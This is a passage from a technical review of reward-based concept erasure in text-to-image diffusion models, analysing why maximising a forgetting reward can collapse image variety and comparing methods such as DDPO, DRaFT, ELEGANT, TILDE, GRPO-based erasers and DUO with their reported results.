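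DDPO can only learn from images that the model already generates. Black and colleagues used it to train a model to follow prompts more closely. Before training, the model never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike". Training on that prompt alone would probably have achieved nothing, because no image would have scored higher for succeeding. The model improved on that prompt only by learning from others.

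### Differentiating through the reward

Many reward functions are themselves neural networks, so a computer can calculate how the score changes as the image changes. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, make use of this. Their method, DRaFT, treats everything from the starting noise $z_T$ to the final score as one long formula and differentiates it with respect to the weights:

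$$\nabla_\theta\; r\big(\text{sample}(\theta, y, z_T),\, y\big)$$

For each image, DRaFT computes the direction in which to change the weights, whereas DDPO has to infer it from many scored examples. Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT raised an aesthetic-quality score more than 200 times faster than DDPO.

Differentiating through every denoising step takes so much memory that *Reward Score Matching* (2026) calls it prohibitive at scale. Clark and colleagues reduce the memory use by training only low-rank add-ons and recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. They also introduce DRaFT-K, which differentiates through only the last $K$ steps. The gradients tended to explode when they differentiated through all 50 steps, and using only the last step gave better results.

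DRaFT can't use a yes-or-no reward directly. A tiny change to an image almost never changes the reward, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. A forgetting reward for DRaFT has to vary continuously, like one based on the CLIP similarity between an image and the phrase "Van Gogh style".

One of Clark and colleagues' experiments comes close to unlearning. They used an object detector to look for people in images of a farmers' market and trained the model to lower the detector's scores. Most of the original images had people in the background, but after training, the images contained only vegetables. They didn't measure how varied those images were.

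### Why variety earns nothing

For a single prompt, the average reward is

$$J(p) = \sum_x p(x\mid y)\, r(x)$$

Each image contributes its reward multiplied by its probability, which makes $J$ linear in the output distribution. If we mix two distributions in any proportion, the average reward of the mixture is the same mixture of their average rewards:

$$J\big(\lambda p + (1-\lambda) q\big) = \lambda J(p) + (1-\lambda) J(q)$$

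A mixture therefore never scores higher than the better of its two parts. If some image has the highest reward, a model that produces only that image scores at least as high as any other model.

Training by likelihood, unlike maximising a reward, penalises a model for losing variety. Suppose half the training images are harbours and half are portraits. A model that produces each kind half the time has an average log-likelihood of $\log 0.5$, or about −0.69. If the model produces harbours 99% of the time, the average falls to about −2.31, and if it never produces portraits, the average is minus infinity. The noise-prediction loss isn't exactly a likelihood, but it protects variety in a similar way.

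To see what the linear objective can do, suppose a model produces five kinds of image from a prompt for a painting, and a concept score measures how much each looks like a Van Gogh. The forgetting reward is the negative of this score.

| Kind of image | Concept score | Original model | Van Gogh removed | Reward maximised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Impressionist | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
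| Watercolour | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Photo | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Blank canvas | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Average concept score | | 0.254 | 0.184 | 0.050 |

The fourth column shows the probabilities with Van Gogh removed and the rest rescaled to add up to 1. This is what most people would want from unlearning, yet its average score is far worse than a model that produces only blank canvases would get. Even a small amount of variety lowers the reward. If a tenth of the blank canvases became photos, the average concept score would rise from 0.05 to 0.06.

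Clark and colleagues saw this kind of collapse when they trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 for aesthetic quality on 45 animal names. The images improved at first, but the model eventually produced very similar images with high scores. They tried to prevent this by randomly switching off parts of the network that computed the reward, but variety collapsed even when they switched off 95% at a time. The linear formula suggests that this failed because a randomly varying reward averages out to a fixed reward for each image, so the objective is still linear.

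### Graded and yes-or-no rewards

The reward in the example is graded, so it continues to rise after Van Gogh's style has gone from the images. A watercolour scores better than an Impressionist painting, and a photo scores better than a watercolour. The blank canvas alone has the best score, so a model maximises the reward only by always producing it. A graded reward with a single best image therefore makes the model collapse to that image if training reaches the optimum.

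Suppose the reward is instead 1 for any image with a concept score below 0.25 and 0 for the rest. The original model then averages 0.40. The model with Van Gogh removed averages 1, but so does a model that produces only blank canvases or only Impressionist paintings. Maximising a yes-or-no reward can therefore lead to collapse, though it doesn't have to, because a varied set of concept-free images earns the same average reward as a uniform one.

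The cut-off also affects neighbouring concepts. With a threshold of 0.20 instead of 0.25, Impressionist paintings would count as Van Goghs, and training would remove them too. A yes-or-no reward also gives DDPO nothing to learn from if every image for a prompt shows the target, because all the images get the same reward. A graded reward avoids this, since some Van Goghs score lower than others.

### How training can settle on a narrow solution

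When many distributions tie for the best reward, the outcome depends on the training process. Even without any randomness, training can narrow the output. To see this, give each of the five kinds of image one adjustable number $\theta_i$, and obtain the probabilities by exponentiating these numbers and dividing by the total. The gradient of the average reward is then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} = p_i\,(r_i - J)$$

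All kinds of image without the concept get the same reward, but the gradient is larger for kinds that are already common. Impressionist paintings therefore gain share relative to photos. If we follow this gradient in very small steps until Van Gogh has fallen to 1%, Impressionist paintings reach about 82%, compared with 50% if we just remove Van Gogh. Blank canvases end at about 1% instead of 5%.

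This narrowing depends on how the weights control the probabilities. An update that multiplied the probability of every kind of image without the concept by the same factor would preserve their proportions. A diffusion model has no separate weight for each kind of image, so the calculation doesn't predict how far a real model would narrow. It does show that training can favour some kinds of image over others even when they all earn the same reward.

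Random sampling can narrow the output further. For example, a simpler method might generate images, keep 20 that are concept-free, reset the probabilities to match those 20, and repeat. Each round loses some variety by chance, and a kind of image missing from one round never comes back. In the starting distribution, which has Van Gogh removed, two images have a 64% chance of being different kinds. After 20 rounds, that chance averages 23%.

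In *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) deliberately trigger a similar collapse to make language models forget private information.

DDPO changes the probabilities more gradually, so chance should have a weaker effect in any one round. But each prompt can still get few samples. With 256 images spread over 45 prompts, each prompt gets about six images per round, and a kind of image with a 15% probability would be missing from those six about 38% of the time.

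The model also uses the same weights for every prompt, so the easiest way to raise the reward may be one change that works for all of them. Black and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 45 animals also changed images of other animals and, to a lesser degree, everyday objects. In their experiment with animals doing things such as playing chess, nearly all the images became more cartoon-like or artistic, although the reward wasn't designed to encourage this. They suggest that such scenes may appear more often as cartoons in the original training data, or that the model that computed the reward may recognise cartoons more easily.

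A forgetting reward could cause a similar shared shift, spreading the softly lit meadow imagined earlier to portraits and harbours.

### Adding a penalty for leaving the original model

To protect variety, the objective needs a term that isn't linear in the output distribution. The usual choice is the KL divergence from the original model, $p_{\text{pre}}$:

$$J_\alpha(p) = \sum_x p(x)\,r(x) \;-\; \alpha \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{pre}}(x)}$$

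The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best distribution, define

$$p_\alpha(x) = \frac{p_{\text{pre}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\alpha}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p_{\text{pre}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\alpha}$$

Substituting this into the objective gives

$$J_\alpha(p) = \alpha\log Z - \alpha\,\text{KL}(p\,\Vert\,p_\alpha)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$, and the KL divergence is zero only when $p$ equals $p_\alpha$. The only optimum is therefore $p_\alpha$, which is the original distribution with each image's probability multiplied by $e^{r(x)/\alpha}$ and then rescaled. This is called a tilted distribution.

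The penalty makes narrow outputs expensive. In the example, removing Van Gogh has a KL divergence of $\log(1/0.40)$, or 0.92, while producing only blank canvases has one of $\log(1/0.02)$, or 3.91. The best balance depends on $\alpha$ and on the shape of the reward. The table shows the tilted distribution as percentages, with minus the concept score as the graded reward:

| Kind of image | Original | Graded, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Graded, $\alpha = 0.033$ | Graded, $\alpha = 0.02$ | Yes-or-no, $\alpha = 0.2$ |
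|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 60.0 | 30.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Impressionist | 20.0 | 24.6 | 6.0 | 0.3 | 49.5 |
| Watercolour | 12.0 | 19.9 | 8.9 | 0.9 | 29.7 |
| Photo | 6.0 | 13.4 | 10.9 | 2.0 | 14.8 |
| Blank canvas | 2.0 | 12.2 | 73.0 | 96.8 | 4.9 |

With the graded reward, setting $\alpha = 0.1$ multiplies each probability by $e^{-10\times\text{score}}$ and leaves Van Gogh in 30% of images. Setting $\alpha = 0.02$ changes the multiplier to $e^{-50\times\text{score}}$ and gives 96.8% blank canvases. No setting in between removes Van Gogh without leaving most images blank. When Van Gogh is down to about 1% of images, nearly three quarters are blank.

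The yes-or-no reward is the same for all the concept-free kinds, so it does not determine their relative proportions. Tilting with the same KL penalty preserves the original proportions, and with them the variety. At 1% Van Gogh, the other four probabilities are almost exactly those we get by removing Van Gogh and rescaling. This result requires the reward to be equal for all concept-free images. TILDE's penalty uses a threshold, which also limits the effect of the scores.

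The graded reward also harms the neighbouring concept. The original model produces more than three Impressionist paintings for every photo, but at $\alpha = 0.033$ the ratio falls to about one painting for every two photos. Direct suppression has the same weakness because its reward is implicitly graded too. ESD's formula, which divides $p(x)$ by $p(c\mid x)^\eta$, describes a tilted distribution with the graded reward $-\log p(c\mid x)$ and $\alpha = 1/\eta$.

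### Training towards the tilted distribution

Even with the formula for $p_\alpha$, we still need a model that samples from it. *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to train one. It uses "reward collapse" as a broader term than "mode collapse", covering loss of variety, moving far from the training data, and producing poor images that score well because of errors in the reward.

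Their method, ELEGANT, adds a learned steering term $u_t$ to each denoising step. It also learns a new distribution $\nu$ for the starting noise, to replace the original $\nu_0$. Tang (2024), in *Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control*, gives a rigorous treatment of the approach and writes the objective as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x) - \frac{\alpha}{2}\int \frac{\lVert u_t\rVert^2}{\sigma_t^2}\,dt - \alpha\log\frac{\nu(z_T)}{\nu_0(z_T)}\right]$$

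where $\sigma_t$ is the amount of noise added at each moment. The two penalties add up to the KL divergence between the new and original sampling processes. Strong steering is expensive, and so is choosing starting noise that was originally rare.

Some starting noises lead to high-reward images more often than others, and the model must use them more often to match the tilted distribution. Steering alone can't change how often each starting noise occurs, so ELEGANT also learns $\nu$. Uehara and colleagues prove that the exact solution generates images from $p_\alpha$, but neural networks only approximate that solution, and using a finite number of steps also adds error.

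They tested the effect on variety by generating eight-letter DNA sequences intended to bind strongly to certain human proteins. A neural network trained on half the available data supplied the reward, and they also knew the true binding activity. They measured variety by the average number of single-letter edits needed to turn one generated sequence into another.

The original model scored 5.3 for variety. After training without a KL penalty, the model produced the same sequence every time, so variety fell to 0.0. With $\alpha = 0.005$, variety fell to 2.5 under ELEGANT and to 2.2 under a DDPO-like method with a KL penalty. Both methods raised the average learned reward from 0.45 to 0.98.

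Variety still fell by more than half with the penalty. With $\alpha = 0.005$, an increase of 0.1 in the reward multiplies a sequence's probability by $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, so the tilted distribution is itself narrow. Even perfect training would therefore lose variety, so the drop doesn't mean that the penalty failed.

In a related test, Uehara and colleagues compared the learned reward with the true binding activity. They used $\alpha = 0.01$ for the two methods with a KL penalty:

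| Method | Learned reward | True binding activity |
|---|---|---|
| No KL penalty | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| No KL penalty, last part of sampling only | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| DDPO-like method with KL penalty | 0.987 | 0.84 |
| ELEGANT | 0.989 | 0.88 |

Without the penalty, training reached a perfect learned reward by exploiting errors in the reward network. Adapting only the last part of the sampling process, as in DRaFT-K, hardly helped. The penalty slightly lowered the learned reward but raised true binding activity.

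The effect on variety was much smaller on a second biological task, involving fluorescent proteins. ELEGANT raised the learned reward from 0.90 to 0.98, while variety fell from 2.4 to 2.2.

The evidence for images is less direct. Uehara and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 for aesthetic quality without a penalty and observed severe reward collapse by the tenth pass of training. From then on, the reward kept rising but the images were no longer meaningful. Their method, ELEGANT, reached nearly the same final reward (8.62 compared with 8.80) with a much lower KL divergence (0.34 compared with 6.03). Uehara and colleagues show varied example images but measure variety numerically only for the biological sequences.

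### When the penalty may not be enough

Collapse returns when $\alpha$ is very small, because the tilted distribution concentrates on the highest-reward image that the original model could produce as $\alpha$ approaches zero. To explain reward collapse, Tang also offers an upper bound on the distance between the tilted distribution and the original training data, which grows without limit as $\alpha$ shrinks. But a growing upper bound only allows the distance to be large, and doesn't show that it is. The formula for $p_\alpha$ is better evidence because it shows directly where the probability concentrates.

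Uehara and colleagues distinguish a very small $\alpha$ from an $\alpha$ of zero, which removes the penalty entirely, so the best image may be one that the original model would never produce. Black and colleagues trained models without a penalty. When they rewarded images that are hard to compress, the model eventually produced only noise. When they rewarded images for showing the right number of animals, the model learned to write something like that number on the image. One image of eight turtles had "sixx ttutttas" written above them. For a forgetting reward, the equivalent might be a meaningless pattern that CLIP rates as very unlike a Van Gogh.

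Researchers also disagree about how well the penalty works. Black and colleagues left it out, citing work on language models that suggests it may do no better than stopping training early. They instead used the last version of each model saved before its images began to deteriorate.

Clark and colleagues compared a KL penalty with early stopping and with scaling down the trained add-on, which moves the model part of the way back towards the original. They trained on one measure of human preference and tested whether the gains carried over to another. Scaling down the add-on worked best, but this doesn't show which method best preserves variety. The KL penalty covered only the final denoising step. The overall composition takes shape much earlier, so such a penalty may do little to keep compositions varied.

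The objective averages both the reward and the penalty over the training prompts, so if an editor trains only on prompts for Van Gogh, the penalty doesn't directly protect the images for "Monet" or "a bowl of fruit", even though they depend on the same weights.

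## Has this collapse been observed in unlearning?

Reward maximisation reduced variety when Clark and colleagues tuned a model for attractive animal pictures, and when Uehara and colleagues tuned one to design DNA. Neither group was trying to remove a concept, and there is less evidence from unlearning itself. CARVE, a Stanford student project, reports mode collapse in a reward-based eraser and proposes a sampling remedy. The most direct published test is a single comparison by George and colleagues, who removed Pikachu with DDPO as a check on their own method, TILDE. Other groups have built reward-based erasers, but they mainly report how well the edited models still draw other things, which doesn't measure how varied the pictures are.

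### Removing Pikachu with DDPO

George and colleagues compared TILDE with DDPO in an ablation, a test that changes one component of a method at a time. Both versions edited Stable Diffusion 1.5 through the same kind of low-rank add-on and used the same penalty for images that resemble Pikachu. The penalty is based on the similarity CLIP measures between an image and a description of Pikachu. It is zero up to a similarity of 0.22 and grows quickly beyond that. TILDE trains the model towards its original distribution, reweighted to make images with a higher penalty less likely, whereas the DDPO version only minimises the average penalty.

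A vision-language model then answered yes-or-no questions about what the generated images contained. Erasure is the share of images from Pikachu prompts that no longer show Pikachu. Related retention is the share of images from prompts for neighbouring concepts, such as Squirtle, that still show the prompted concept. General retention is the same measure for unrelated concepts.

| Method | Erasure | Related retention | General retention |
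|---|---|---|---|
| TILDE | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| DDPO | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.33 |

The original model's accuracy is 0.89, so DDPO lost most of its ability to draw unrelated things. George and colleagues call this mode collapse and conclude that TILDE avoids it by sampling images in proportion to their tilted probability.

Retention accuracy can't establish that this collapse has happened, because damage to neighbouring concepts and loss of variety can both lower it, and it doesn't measure variety itself. The opening figure of the TILDE paper includes sample images for "diversity prompts" after reward-based removal of Van Gogh, but a few chosen samples can only illustrate a collapse, not establish one. The paper also reports two scores that compare whole distributions of images, but not for DDPO.

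DDPO also scored 15 percentage points lower than TILDE on neighbours and 55 points lower on unrelated concepts, which is an odd pattern. TILDE trains only on prompts for Pikachu, and if the DDPO run did the same, one would expect more damage to Squirtle than to something unrelated, such as a bus. A collapse could explain the reversal, because a model that draws some cartoon creature for nearly every prompt may occasionally produce Squirtle when asked but will not produce a bus. A general loss of image quality could also explain it, if simple cartoon figures stay recognisable for longer than detailed scenes as images degrade.

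The penalty also does not directly push DDPO to collapse, because it treats all images below the threshold alike, as a yes-or-no reward would. Any narrowing must have come from the training process, which depends on the learning rate, the number of images per round and the length of the run. George and colleagues list these settings for TILDE but not for DDPO. The length of the run is especially important because Black and colleagues relied on stopping DDPO early, and too long a run could make DDPO look much worse than it needs to. The comparison also covers only one concept.

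### Low retention without a reward

The same paper tested other methods on Pikachu, and some of them did similar damage without maximising any reward. One is Scissorhands, which resets the weights most sensitive to the unwanted data.

| Method | Erasure | Related retention | General retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scissorhands | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| DDPO | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| UCE | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
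| EraseFlow | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| ESD-u | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| DUO | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| TILDE | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

UCE is the most useful comparison because a closed-form edit has no reward to exploit, yet it too damaged unrelated concepts more than neighbouring ones. Scissorhands retained even less than DDPO. EraseFlow, like TILDE, is designed to sample in proportion to a stated target, but it kept only 64% of unrelated images correct, so that aim alone doesn't guarantee good retention.

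Very low scores may also come from a run that went wrong. When George and colleagues removed Brad Pitt with MACE, general retention fell to 0.02. In EraseBench, the model still drew every house and hot air balloon correctly after MACE removed "cat". The gap is so large that unsuitable settings seem a more likely cause of the low score than MACE itself. The same could be true of the DDPO run, but nobody can check without its settings.

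### Reward maximisation without a retain set

Of the published erasure methods, the one most similar to DDPO did much less damage. In *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues (2026) removed each of 20 kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.5. They trained a classifier to recognise the 20 kinds and used it to compute the reward. If the classifier gives an image a 90% probability of showing a dog, the reward for forgetting dogs is 1 out of 10.

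The critic-guided method adds a second network to DDPO, the critic, which looks at the half-finished image and predicts the final reward. Where DDPO credits each step with the full reward, this method credits it with the difference between the actual reward and that prediction. With $V$ for the critic's prediction, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,y)\,\big(r(x,y)-V(z_t,y,t)\big)\Big]$$

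Subtracting $V$ makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average. The critic sees only the state before the step, so for any given state its contribution is

$$V\int p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,y)\,dz_{t-1} = V\,\nabla_\theta\!\int p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,y)\,dz_{t-1} = V\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The method therefore maximises the same average reward as DDPO would, and variety still earns nothing.

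Identifying the object is hard for the critic because early latents are mostly noise. Vysotskyi and colleagues found that, across all stages of denoising, a critic that receives the step number identified the object correctly 43% of the time, compared with 30% for one that doesn't.

The objective doesn't protect other concepts. Training uses 80 prompts for the target, with no retain set and no penalty for leaving the original distribution. Vysotskyi and colleagues limit how much each round can change the model by capping large gradients and removing any incentive to change a step's probability by more than 0.01%. But they measure that change against the model at the start of each round, so small changes can add up over many rounds.

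The short training may also restrain the model in practice. Each round uses 16 images, compared with 256 in Black and colleagues' DDPO runs, and a run lasts 100 to 250 rounds, so the model learns from 1,600 to 4,000 images in total.

Vysotskyi and colleagues evaluated the edited models with the UnlearnCanvas classifier. These are their results for removing objects, with figures for other methods that they took from an earlier comparison:

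| Method | Target removed (%) | Other objects still correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Critic-guided | 95.4 | 81.6 |
| UCE | 94.3 | 39.4 |
| ESD | 92.2 | 55.8 |
| SalUn | 86.9 | 96.4 |
| Concept Ablation | 46.7 | 90.1 |

On average, reward maximisation removed the target most often and still preserved the other objects far better than ESD or UCE. Accuracy on the other objects was 96% after removing rabbits but 65% after removing fish. These scores aren't directly comparable with the Pikachu results, because the models, prompts and judges differ, but they are evidence against the idea that maximising a forgetting reward inevitably ruins unrelated concepts.

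The method also reduced nudity, using a public detector of explicit images as the reward. A separate detector found 40 exposed body parts in its images, compared with 743 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The average CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, was 30.3, compared with 31.3 for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Vysotskyi and colleagues' only evidence on variety is sample images from successive stages of training. They say the model usually replaces the missing object with another object, a person or plausible background, and does not collapse into noise. But a model can lose variety without producing noise, as in the earlier hypothetical example of a model that repeats the same meadow.

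They also compared their method directly with DDPO, but only in tuning for aesthetic quality, where their method reached a higher reward with less noisy gradients. That comparison can't show whether DDPO would have damaged unrelated concepts in unlearning, or whether the critic would have prevented that damage.

### Comparing images within a group

Two of the newer erasers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without a critic. For each prompt, the model generates a group of images, and training compares each image's reward with the others in the group:

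$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. Steps that led to images with a positive $A_i$ become more probable, and steps that led to images with a negative one become less probable.

Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafeDiffusion-R1* that this should suit unlearning, because rewards for unsafe prompts tend to be larger and more variable than rewards for harmless ones. Without rescaling, the unsafe prompts would dominate training, and the model could overcorrect and damage unrelated concepts.

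Rescaling can also magnify tiny differences in reward. Suppose seven of eight images receive the same reward and the eighth receives slightly less. The seven get an $A_i$ of about 0.38 and the eighth about −2.65, whether the gap is 1 or 0.001. In practice, a small constant added to $\sigma_r$ reduces this effect for extremely small gaps. A continuous reward such as CLIP similarity almost never gives exact ties, so training can keep responding strongly to tiny differences between images after the target has disappeared from all of them. Those differences may have nothing to do with the target. Preventing this requires a reward that levels off, a penalty for drifting or a decision to stop.

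### A second reward for other concepts

*FlowErase-RL* (2026) uses GRPO to remove concepts from FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast version of the FLUX image model. FLUX is a flow-matching model, so it learns the direction from noise towards an image instead of predicting the noise. To remove an object such as a church, the method generates images from prompts that mention a church and rewards those that CLIP matches to a rewritten prompt without one. The rewritten prompt is therefore a kind of anchor. For nudity, the reward also includes an image detector's scores, with unsafe content counting twice as heavily as safe content.

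For objects and styles, this reward alone damaged the model's other abilities. The method therefore adds a second reward, which it applies to prompts unrelated to the target. Each of these prompts $y$ comes with a reference image $x_{\text{ref}}$:

$$r_{\text{keep}} = \text{CLIP}(x,y) - 0.5\,\big[1-\cos(x,x_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

The first term rewards images that match the prompt. The second penalises images that are far from the reference image in CLIP's space. Each training batch uses one reward or the other, chosen at random. The probability of choosing the second reward rises by 0.05 if a running average of the erasure reward reaches 0.7, and falls by 0.05 if the average drops below 0.4.

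The method removed the ten Imagenette objects, one at a time. A classifier's recognition of the removed object fell to less than 1% of its original level, while recognition of the other nine stayed at about 98% of its original level. But the ten objects are not close neighbours of one another.

Removing several objects at once was harder:

| Objects removed | Target recognition left (%) | Recognition of other objects left (%) | FID |
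|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 97.5 | 38.9 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 91.5 | 45.6 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 71.3 | 50.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | none left to test | 75.1 |

Results also depended on the model. Removing nudity from FLUX slightly raised the CLIP score on ordinary prompts, from 31.3 to 32.6, but removing it from Stable Diffusion 1.4 lowered the score from 33.1 to 28.4 and worsened FID from 34.9 to 56.4. *FlowErase-RL* suggests that the smaller model is easier to disturb. Most other unlearning tests use this older family of models, so the good retention on FLUX may not carry over to them.

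One ablation, which drops the second reward, comes close to testing a forgetting reward by itself. In that run, the method failed to remove gas pumps. The classifier still recognised them 89% as often as before, and recognition of the other objects stayed at 98%. CLIP match and FID were both worse than with the second reward. Because the method didn't remove gas pumps, the run can't show what happens to other concepts when reward maximisation succeeds.

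The second reward might even reduce variety. It compares every image for a prompt with the same reference image, so a model that reproduced that image each time would avoid the penalty. For "a dog on a beach", a model that generates many different dogs will usually score worse than one that always generates the dog in the reference. A KL penalty would discourage this loss of variety. The general GRPO objective in *FlowErase-RL* includes one, but the formula for the erasure updates leaves it out.

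The formula implies this narrowing, but nobody has shown that it occurs in the edited model. The evaluation calculated recognition rates from 500 images of each object, all generated from a single prompt template such as "an image of a church". A straightforward check would be to compare these images with one another, before and after the edit, which would measure variety directly. The same comparison would work on the images from tests by Vysotskyi and colleagues, who generated 20 for each combination of object and style, and by George and colleagues, who generated eight per prompt.

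### Steering the reward towards safety

Kumar and colleagues use a reward that needs no detector of unsafe images. A CLIP-style model turns a set of safe descriptions and a set of unsafe ones into vectors. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a "safe" direction $v$. If a prompt's text vector $c$ points away from $v$, the method treats the prompt as unsafe and shifts its vector before scoring the image:

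$$c' = \frac{c+\alpha v}{\lVert c+\alpha v\rVert}$$

The reward is the cosine between the image's vector and $c'$, and $\alpha$ here sets the strength of the shift. An image therefore scores well if it is safe and still fits the rest of the prompt. Safe prompts keep their original vectors.

Every unsafe prompt moves in the same direction, so the prompts' targets also become more alike. For example, if two unsafe prompts have vectors with a cosine of 0.5 with each other and −0.3 with $v$, the cosine between their shifted vectors is 0.64 when $\alpha = 1$ and 0.87 when $\alpha = 2$. A strong shift could therefore make the model more likely to generate similar images for different unsafe prompts. That would reduce variety between prompts, regardless of how varied the images from each prompt are.

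Several parts of the training reduce drift. The model trains on harmless prompts as well as unsafe ones, GRPO limits the size of each update, and Kumar and colleagues add a KL term. In their results, the share of inappropriate images fell from 48.9% to 18.1%, and detections of nudity fell from 646 to 15. Some versions trained only on unsafe prompts about nudity also produced less harmful content of other kinds.

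The main evidence of retention is the score on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether images contain the requested objects with the right numbers, colours and positions. It rose from 42.1% to 47.8%. But the harmless training prompts in several versions were written in the style of GenEval, so part of the gain may come from training on similar prompts. A higher score also doesn't rule out mode collapse.

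*ForceForget*, presented at ICML 2026, also uses reinforcement learning to maximise a "concept erasing reward". It limits the edit with a "Safe Adapter", which changes part of the text representation as it enters the cross-attention layers, to remove the unsafe part of a prompt and keep the harmless parts. According to its abstract, benign images keep their high fidelity, which is again a claim about quality rather than variety.

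### Learning from pairs of images

DUO, short for direct unlearning optimisation, suggests that learning from preferences need not damage unrelated concepts. Vysotskyi and colleagues describe it as learning from pairs of images, one safe and one unsafe. George and colleagues place DUO in the same broad family as DDPO, but their results for the two methods are very different:

| Targets removed with DUO | Erasure | Related retention | General retention |
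|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Characters and celebrities | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Styles | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

General retention stayed close to the original model's 0.89 in every category. Weak erasure can't explain this for characters and celebrities, where DUO removed the target from 97% of images.

Preference optimisation differs from plain reward maximisation because the original model is part of its objective. Rearranging the earlier formula for the tilted distribution $p_\alpha$ expresses the reward in terms of that distribution and the original one, $p_{\text{pre}}$:

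$$r(x) = \alpha\log\frac{p_\alpha(x)}{p_{\text{pre}}(x)} + \alpha\log Z$$

For a safe image $x^+$ and an unsafe image $x^-$ from the same prompt, the constant $\alpha\log Z$ cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. The model $p$ can therefore learn from the pair without a separate reward function. Standard preference optimisation minimises

$$-\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \alpha\left[\log\frac{p(x^+)}{p_{\text{pre}}(x^+)} - \log\frac{p(x^-)}{p_{\text{pre}}(x^-)}\right]$$

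where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The margin $m$ measures how far the model has shifted towards the safe image and away from the unsafe one, compared with the original model.

The strength of each update is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.5 at the start, when the model and the original agree, and about 0.007 when $m$ reaches 5. Once the model clearly favours the safe image, that pair has almost no further effect. Updates from a graded forgetting reward do not shrink in this way. Training on a fixed set of pairs also avoids DDPO's tendency to favour images that are already common.

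The restraint is limited because the loss shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so very long training can still move the model a long way. The pairs also don't directly constrain images outside them. For diffusion models, the method has to approximate the probabilities of finished images.

These limits appear in neighbouring concepts. After DUO removed Brad Pitt, general retention was 0.86 but related retention was only 0.28. When the target was Pikachu, related retention was almost the same for DUO (0.63) and DDPO (0.61), but retention of unrelated concepts was 0.85 for DUO and 0.33 for DDPO. DUO's restraint may account for that gap, but the two methods also differ in their training data and in how they update the model. George and colleagues report only accuracy and CLIP match for DUO on Pikachu, so its images of unrelated concepts could be correct but repetitive.

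## Would the usual scores notice either failure?

Tests of unlearned models usually report erasure accuracy, retention accuracy, CLIP score and FID. Retention accuracy can reveal collateral damage if the test prompts include close neighbours. But none of these scores measures how much a prompt's images differ from one another, so all four can stay good while the model loses variety.

### Accuracy and CLIP scores

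Erasure accuracy measures only whether the target is absent, so a broken model scores very well on it. When George and colleagues removed Van Gogh with MACE, erasure was 1.00, but related and general retention were both 0.00. Their results for ESD-x on Pikachu show the same three figures, along with CLIP scores of exactly 0. Even the ruined MACE models have CLIP scores between 16 and 22, so the zeros probably mean that the ESD-x run produced no usable images. The average for characters still includes this run, which lowers ESD-x's general retention from 0.73 to 0.55.

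Retention accuracy exposes this kind of breakdown, but the result depends on which prompts are used. After DUO removed Monet's style, general retention was 0.88, close to the original model's overall accuracy of 0.89, while related retention was 0.12. A single average over both kinds of prompt would hide most of that damage. For example, if a test covers 60 concepts and accuracy falls from 0.89 to 0.12 on four neighbours but stays the same on the other 56, the overall average falls only to 0.84.

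Like retention accuracy, the CLIP score can't detect repetition, because repeating a well-matched image doesn't change the average. It also isn't very sensitive to damage to neighbours. After Concept Ablation removed Mickey Mouse, 32% of the images for neighbouring characters showed what the prompt described, and their CLIP score was 32.4. With EraseDiff, 75% did, and the score was 34.1. The two methods therefore differed by 43 percentage points in accuracy but only 1.7 in CLIP score. For TILDE, the score also isn't fully independent of training, since George and colleagues use the same CLIP model to calculate the training penalty and the test scores.

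### How pooling hides a collapse

FID compares two pools of images. An image-recognition network turns each image into a list of features, and each pool is then summarised by the average $\mu$ of those features and their covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how they vary together:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

A model might be tested on 100 prompts for unrelated scenes, such as a harbour, a portrait and a bowl of fruit. If each prompt gave many different pictures before the edit but only one picture of its scene afterwards, the pooled images would still look varied because they would show 100 different scenes.

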